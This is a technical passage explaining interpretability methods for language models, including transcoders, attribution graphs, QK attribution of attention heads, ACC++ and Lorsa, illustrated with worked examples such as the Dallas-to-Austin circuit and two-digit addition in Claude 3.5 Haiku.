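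### Transcoders

SAEs are less suited to finding edges that pass through an MLP. Many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it. Patching shows how the first feature affects the second on one input, but the effect may differ on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching it on one sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

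A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP itself:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the entries of z are the activations of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it writes to the residual stream. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero.

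If both MLPs have transcoders, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t at the same position is a simple product:

contribution = z_s(x) · (d_s · e_t)

Here d_s is the decoder vector of s and e_t is the encoder vector of t. Only the first factor depends on the input. For example, if the decoder vector of a "Texas" feature and the encoder vector of a later "say Austin" feature have a dot product of 0.5, then a Texas activation of 2 always adds 1.0 to the input of the "say Austin" feature, whatever the rest of the text is. When the two features are at different positions, the information also has to pass through an attention head, so the formula includes the head's OV matrix and its attention weight, which does depend on the input.

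Dunefsky and colleagues also used the weights to interpret features without looking at any text. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token would activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish surnames.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

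### The replacement model

Anthropic's method of March 2025, which Ameisen and colleagues describe, extends this to the whole model. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer l is therefore a sum over all layers k up to l:

ŷ_l = Σ_k D_{k→l} · a_k

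where a_k contains the activations of the features in layer k and D_{k→l} contains what they write to layer l. The activations come from a function that sets everything below a threshold to zero. Anthropic trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest ones, an average of 88 and 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction errors were 11.5 and 21.7 percent.

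When these reconstructions replaced the real MLP outputs in the 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, the two models disagree too often for the replacement to substitute for the original, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer.

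For each prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the mechanisms are the same, because the corrections guarantee it even if the transcoder's features are meaningless.

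### From the replacement model to a graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, all direct interactions between features are linear. The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear paths from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t. These paths can run through the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

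Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.0 from Texas features, 0.6 from "say a capital" features and 0.4 from an error node, for a total input of 2.0. If its threshold is 1.5, removing the Texas features leaves an input of 1.0 and switches the feature off, so its activation falls by 2.0 rather than by the 1.0 they contributed. Edge weights show how a feature's input was divided among its sources in one run, but they don't always predict the effect of an intervention.

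The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example, the three edges become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The influence of one node on another is then the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its edges:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

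If the Texas features receive 0.9 of their input from the token "Dallas" and supply 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", the path from "Dallas" through Texas to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Attention rollout multiplies weights along paths in the same way. Because the weights use absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as an equally strong edge that promotes it.

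By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the threshold had the following effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
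| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph. Errors and pruned nodes count as missing.

The remaining features often overlap in meaning, so researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". In a similar acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered there, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The diagrams in their papers show supernodes, so the diagrams depend on a researcher's judgement as well as on the model.

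The researchers then test the graph by intervening in the original model. They change a supernode's activations, often to the negative of their original values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They don't let the model recompute MLP outputs within the range of layers where they intervene, to avoid counting a feature's effect twice.

Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed. If the graph contains the chain Dallas → Texas → "say Austin", inhibiting Dallas will almost automatically lower Texas, because the intervention acts through the same fixed weights the researchers used to calculate the edge. The experiment mainly tests whether "say Austin" and the output also change. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so they cannot observe effects on where the model attends.

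### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". The answer depends on both the state and the instruction to name its capital, as in the two-step mechanism, but the graph also contains shortcuts to the answer.

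When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected the Texas features. When the "say a capital" features were inhibited, the model's answer was no longer a capital. These results are evidence that the computation has two separate branches that meet shortly before the output.

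To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the two-step mechanism.

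The swap is good evidence that the model can use a state to find its capital, and that the same later step works for both states. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on this route in a normal run. Researchers choose how strongly to inhibit one group of features and activate the other, and a strong enough intervention may override a shortcut that usually contributes a lot. Some swaps worked only with a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues note that the new features in those swaps did not represent a US state, and suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

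An August 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups describes a similar result in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Claude. Gemma also activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and its graph had additional paths directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers used open tools, including Neuronpedia, a public website where users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by then.

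### How closely the graphs match the model

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Completeness, in an unpruned graph, is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

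Longer paths may explain this difference. If 80 percent of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, a two-step path retains 64 percent of the influence and a four-step path only 41 percent. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths because one feature can write to many layers. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

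The joint report tested several designs on GPT-2 and also found that cross-layer transcoders generally had somewhat better replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters. Training the transcoders further to match the whole model's outputs reduced the mismatch but did not improve the replacement score. Adding a linear shortcut to the single-layer transcoders made their reconstructions more accurate but did not improve the score either. Imitating the model more closely therefore doesn't necessarily make the graph more complete.

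Neither score measures whether the features interact in the original model as they do in the graph. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the features' influence on each other in the graph was 0.72. Influence also predicted how much ablating a feature changed the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, though the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

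In a more demanding test of the whole model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared its effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. The direction of the effects diverged gradually, but their size could become completely wrong, and larger transcoders did worse on size than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation causes the errors in size, because normalisation in the original model would rescale the residual stream after a change.

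The Dallas experiments still succeeded, but they changed whole groups of features and mostly checked whether other groups became stronger or weaker. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation very coarse, since they also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test without predicting the size of the effects, or what happens when a single feature changes.

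The published examples were also selected from a larger set. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes are the most visible gap in the graphs. They hold the difference between the model and its replacement. They affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show how the model recognised the request as harmful. An explanation would be especially useful for unusual text like this, which differs from what the transcoder saw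 in training.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, though sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature was suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations with a user. When the user asks which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays, these features lead the model to apologise for not knowing. When the question is about someone the model knows about, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the "can't answer" features. The graph for the Jordan question therefore omits the features whose suppression allowed the model to answer. Researchers can add them if they already suspect that they matter. In this case, they compared prompts about known and unknown people and included the features that were active on either.

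Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has edges from "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model attended to "Sally", which the two-head explanation of induction heads does explain. Later methods, described in the next section, add the missing QK computation to the graph.

### From one prompt to many

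An attribution graph describes a single prompt. The joint report compares it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. The graph can show how a model calculates 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To satisfy the fourth condition, the same features would have to appear in the graphs of many prompts.

Prompts that a model completes with the same word often don't activate the same features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew larger, which is the feature splitting that also affects SAEs. Grouping these features into a supernode gives every graph a node with the same label, but the features behind the label can differ from prompt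 to prompt.

Transcoders offer a possible way around this, because part of every edge does not depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the direct connection from feature s to feature t through the residual stream has the weight

V_st = (Σ_l d_{s→l}) · e_t

where the sum runs over the layers at which s writes before t reads. Computing V for all pairs would give a single wiring diagram for the entire replacement model, except for connections through attention.

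In practice, interference makes such a diagram hard to read. Features in superposition overlap, so most pairs have some weight between them. Many of these weights never matter, because the two features are never active together. For a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the top one-millionth of positive weights, many connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

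Ameisen and colleagues therefore also weighted the connections by how often and how strongly both features are active:

weight = V_st · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over many tokens. If s and t are never active together, the result is zero. With this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But some pairs with a tiny V now ranked near the top because they often occur together, so the measure partly reflects co-occurrence. It also misses suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the strong negative connection between them gets a weight of zero.

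### Two-digit addition

Restricting the diagram to a narrow task worked much better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. Because they had tested every possible input, they could also describe exactly when each feature was active on the task instead of guessing from samples of text.

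For 36 + 59, the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. One group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates features for sums ending in 5. Another group responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and activates features for sums near 92. Together, these two sets of sum features lead the model to answer 95.

The features that respond to a pair of numbers resemble entries in a lookup table. There is a mathematical reason why a feature cannot respond to a sum in general without such an intermediate step. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is the sum of one term for the first number and one for the second, g(a) + h(b). Suppose a feature should be active whenever the sum is 5, so it needs a positive input for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

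[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the left side is positive, at least one of the brackets on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 suppressed the path for the last digit but left the path for the size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact answers.

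The study also showed that labels can be unreliable. The researchers first thought one feature represented "sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in ordinary texts. When they tested all the additions, they found that it represented "6 plus 9". For most topics, they have no complete set of inputs that would reveal such a mistake.

The best evidence that features recur also comes from addition. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the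 prediction to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed later features that lead to 27. These addition features are much closer to reusable parts than a feature for saying "during" in certain contexts.

But the table-like entries may come partly from the transcoder. The joint report cites evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task don't show this structure. According to the report, a transcoder is trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so it can split one smooth curve into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict. They regard their features as more and less precise versions of the same method, but they concede that the features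 may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

A similar question arises for the greater-than task. The AI company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found features for narrow ranges of years, such as one active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, with no obvious use in the task. According to the joint report, the narrow ranges probably arise because sparse transcoder training rewards them. The report suggests studying graphs for many different years to get a more general picture.

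### Steps that a transcoder can merge

A transcoder can also leave out steps that the model takes. Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The cross-layer transcoder reduced all of them to features in the first layer. Models often repeat information like this because the vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer. After normalisation, anything an early layer wrote shrinks unless later layers amplify it. Merging the repetitions makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that a single missing feature will interrupt a path.

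However, the longer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter graph, from the cross-layer transcoder, does not show this loop. If the original model has one, the shorter graph describes a different mechanism that produces the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether it does, since the longer graph also describes a replacement model. Critics who favour decomposing the weights object more generally that attribution graphs describe the connections of a replacement model rather than the network's own weights.

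An experiment could help decide between the two graphs. Inhibiting the Denmark features in an early layer should weaken the representation of Copenhagen in later layers if the loop is real, but leave it unchanged if the model only passes Copenhagen along from the first layer. The experiment would have to measure the later representation in the original model's activations, because the cross-layer transcoder computes its Copenhagen features in the first layer, before the intervention could affect them.

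## Explaining why an attention head attends where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

For multiple-choice questions, the reason a head attends where it does is nearly the whole explanation, and the graph omits it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model in what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answered "B", and the graph had an edge from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. If the model had wrongly chosen C, the graph would presumably have looked the same with C in place of B.

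Ameisen and colleagues listed this gap among the limitations of their method, and it remains in more recent work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, freezes the attention patterns and traces effects only through the heads' OV circuits. The graphs also don't show which heads carry an edge, because each edge sums the contributions of all heads that connect the two features.

### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

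Before the softmax, the attention score s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_j is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual vectors when the other stays fixed. One can therefore multiply it out like a product of two sums. An SAE trained on the residual stream writes each vector as a sum of features (activation f_m times direction v_m), a constant b and an error ε. Inserting this sum on both sides gives

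s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) · f_n(x_j) · (v_mᵀ W_QᵀW_K v_n) + terms that contain b or ε

Kamath and colleagues use the name QK attribution for splitting an attention score into terms, one for each pair of a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position. The terms add up exactly to the score. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest. In many models, queries and keys are also rotated so that the score depends on the distance between the two positions. The formula for the terms leaves out this rotation.

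Suppose a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2.0 at the last position, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 1.5 at "1945". If the weights connect them with a strength of 0.8, this pair adds 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score. The constant b on the query side might also interact with "correct answer" and add another 0.9. At "1776" the "correct answer" feature is inactive, so both terms are zero.

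Claude 3.5 Haiku had both kinds of term. The heads that selected the option tended to attend to correct answers in any context because of the constant, and did so more strongly when a multiple-choice answer was due. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism. They could not fully explain why "correct answer" was active on 1945. Features for the end of World War II contributed, but error nodes hid most of the contributions from other positions.

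For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, QK attribution recovers a version of the two-step induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because the query matches key features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed only the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

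They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" to compensate, which would be another case of self-repair.

Several pairs of query and key features can contribute to an attention score independently. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" matched itself. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. A single label for the head would therefore miss part of why it attends where it does.

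### Which heads carry an edge

Knowing why a head attends to a position is useful only if one also knows what the head contributes to the graph. That contribution is hard to calculate between features in distant layers, because there are so many paths between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross a layer through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so it has 13 possible routes. That gives 2,197 paths over three layers and about 138 billion over ten, not counting the different positions at which a path can stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders don't reduce the number of paths.

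Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has a part that passes through the MLP, a part that stays in the residual stream, and a part that passes through attention. The last part is a sum over heads, and the contribution of one head is its head loading:

loading = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_ij

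Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A_ij is the head's attention weight between their positions. A researcher can pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and use QK attribution to see why those heads attended where they did.

The drawback is that the graph no longer has transcoders, which made the step through an MLP linear. Edges through MLPs are now computed from gradients, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand or make no sense. Two alternatives would have kept the transcoders and replaced or annotated the attention layers. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, the errors of both built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

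### How the model checks a statement

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of bananas and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The graphs for both answers led back to features on the word "banana", and the differences between those features did not explain why the model accepted yellow and rejected red. But the edge from "banana" ran through one group of heads, the concordance heads, for yellow and through another, the discordance heads, for red. In the concordance heads, yellow in the query and banana in the key raised the attention score, while red and banana lowered it. In the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. The heads that attend to "banana" write either "plausible properties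 of things" or "discordant statements" to the residual stream, and the answer depends on which they write.

An ordinary attribution graph would miss this mechanism, because it adds up the heads along each edge. To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues took the question about yellow and replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because a statement counts as correct only if it passes every one of several checks.

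The same heads were involved in processing "18+5=23". The query contained a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which matched the 5 in this statement but not the 6 in "18+6=23". The model again seemed to check a property of the statement without computing the sum. The two groups of heads play the same role for fruit and for arithmetic, which makes them closer to reusable parts than most of what attribution graphs have shown. Kamath and colleagues leave open how many kinds of property these heads can check.

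### What single heads do across ordinary text

QK attribution explains one attention score in one text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying what a head does in general. The tool displays a head's attention across many texts and computes attributions for any pair of tokens. The paper applies it to heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An induction head was the easiest case. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared earlier. A feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in literal induction.

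Another head was known to help compute the length of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. When they reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, the three behaviors formed separate clusters, which is strong evidence that the head is polysemantic.

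A plausible explanation of a head's attention can still give the wrong rule. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. One would expect it to respond to all of them, because the tokenizer splits them all the same way and the attributions paired "current token is 1" with a feature for the following three digits. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions showed the cutoff.

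One of the heads that selects multiple-choice answers has a broader function. The texts that activated it most included dialogues between two speakers and texts with labels for positive and negative sentiment, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the key contained a feature that marked some content as relevant, and the query contained a feature indicating that such content was about to be repeated. The features differed from case to case and were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they aren't sure because they have no description of it precise enough to test on new text.

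The last head Luger and colleagues examined attends to things that don't belong. In a list of countries followed by "Europe", it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country outside Europe. They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed all of them were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the query and key projections, the average is −0.47 for a country and its own cities but close to zero for a country and foreign cities, so the foreign city gets a higher score.

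Ordinary text was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that a Zambian feature was active at "a". An earlier head had written it there by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08.

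The edge from "Ivory" to "a" would look like noise if the nodes were tokens, but the features explain it, and the earlier head completes the path back to "chikumbuso". The rule explains only part of the weight, though. The median weight was 0.27 across the 51 other African countries that Luger and colleagues substituted, so being a different country from Zambia is not enough to produce a weight of 0.87. Many of the texts on which the head is active also don't clearly fit the rule, and some aren't about places.

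### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains an attention score, but what a head moves depends on the attention weights, which the softmax computes only from differences between scores. A pair of features that adds 5 to the score of each of two positions would rank at the top of the attributions for both without affecting the choice between them.

Because positions compete for attention, a head can also prioritize some names over others. If names of aunts score 6 and other names score 3, the head attends almost entirely to an aunt's name when there is one and to another name when there isn't. Attributions for a single pair of positions don't show this. Kamath and colleagues can compute these attributions for every position, but they have to look for important competitors by hand.

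Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain the weight itself. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's QK matrix into singular directions, as Ahmad and colleagues did, and then works as follows:

1. Split what each earlier component wrote to the query position along these directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
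2. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients.
3. Remove the signals one by one, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Draw the removed signals as edges, do the same for the key side, and repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote them.

An earlier version of ACC++ used a linear approximation instead of the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, its graphs averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges, compared with 87 nodes and 215 edges for ACC++. Removing the signals on the smaller graphs' edges still lowers the attention weight below the threshold, so most of the earlier graph was unnecessary for explaining where the heads attend.

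A language model then described each signal based on the texts in which it was strongest. The description fitted those texts reliably better than random ones for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass this test, so the share of well-understood signals is probably lower.

ACC++ also shows that one head can do the same job in response to different signals. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads of GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. If the right name comes first, as in "Mary and John", this mark would point to the wrong name. The same name mover then relies on more general signals about repeated structure, so some of the edges that explain its attention are different.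 Wang and colleagues' circuit covers both word orders but does not show this difference, because its nodes are heads.

ACC++ records that an MLP wrote a signal but does not trace what caused the MLP to write it. The size of the graph depends on the threshold, and Franco and colleagues have only a rule of thumb for setting it.

### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

The head that handles line breaks, long words and years would be easier to understand as three heads. Luger and colleagues point out that polysemanticity in heads need not involve superposition. A head can write in many directions and so keep unrelated behaviors apart on its own, whereas a neuron writes in only one, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Nobody has yet split a head like this one into three and shown that the parts reproduce the original.

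Attention superposition is the opposite case, in which one behavior is spread over several heads and none of them can be understood alone. A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, stored five attention behaviors in two heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that large models do this too, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from training simpler parts to imitate attention layers.

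### Replacing attention layers with sparse parts

Three such methods have features that each write in a single direction, like those of a transcoder. They differ in where the attention pattern comes from:

| Method | Learned parts | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Features of the layer's output | The original heads, before the SAE is applied |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features that move between positions | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature |
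| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | Thousands of small heads | Newly trained QK circuits |

An attention-output SAE shows what a layer has written and at which position, but it does not explain why the layer's heads attended where they did. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added features from such SAEs to attribution graphs in *Progress on Attention*. This made the graphs somewhat easier to read, but less than the researchers had hoped, because readers could often guess the new features from the rest of the graph.

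A multi-token transcoder detects a feature at the source position, moves it using a weighted combination of the original attention patterns, and writes it at the destination. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear patterns, such as one that attends to surprising items in a list. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and more of its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens, as one would expect if behaviors are spread over heads. Some behaviors may be spread over layers too, since an SAE trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Because a multi-token transcoder uses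 the model's own attention patterns, it cannot explain those patterns.

Lorsa, introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025), learns its own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, it replaced each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active per token. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In an automated test, the small heads' behavior was about as easy to describe as that of SAE features. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

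In a larger version for Llama 3.1 8B, six of these heads move the two numbers in "36+62=" to the last position. One responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, one if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three similar heads identify 62.

He and colleagues also estimated how the new heads relate to the original ones. About half of the new heads in Pythia-160M drew at least 90 percent of their output from one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Elsewhere they put the share spread over several heads at about 25 percent.) This evidence again comes from a replacement, and training may divide a behavior differently than the model does. In that case, a new head can draw on several original heads even if each had a clear function.

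Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. Its accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer than the original heads' 64 dimensions. They therefore kept all 64 and had each group of 64 small heads share one QK circuit, so the heads in a group attend for the same reason even if they copy different things. Most of the small heads were never active. An early search found no pairs in which one head feeds another's query or key, as happens in induction.

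The original weights may be high-rank here, meaning that many independent directions matter for the attention score. An induction head needs many directions because it has to match any word with itself, although one sentence can describe its rule. We don't have such a description for the head that finds relevant content. Luger and colleagues think most attention behaviors may need only two to six directions, but some may need nearly as many as a whole head has. Splitting those behaviors into simpler parts would then produce a list of special cases. For example, Lorsa has separate induction heads for last names, for abbreviations and for the token "ve", but a single general induction head might be the better description.

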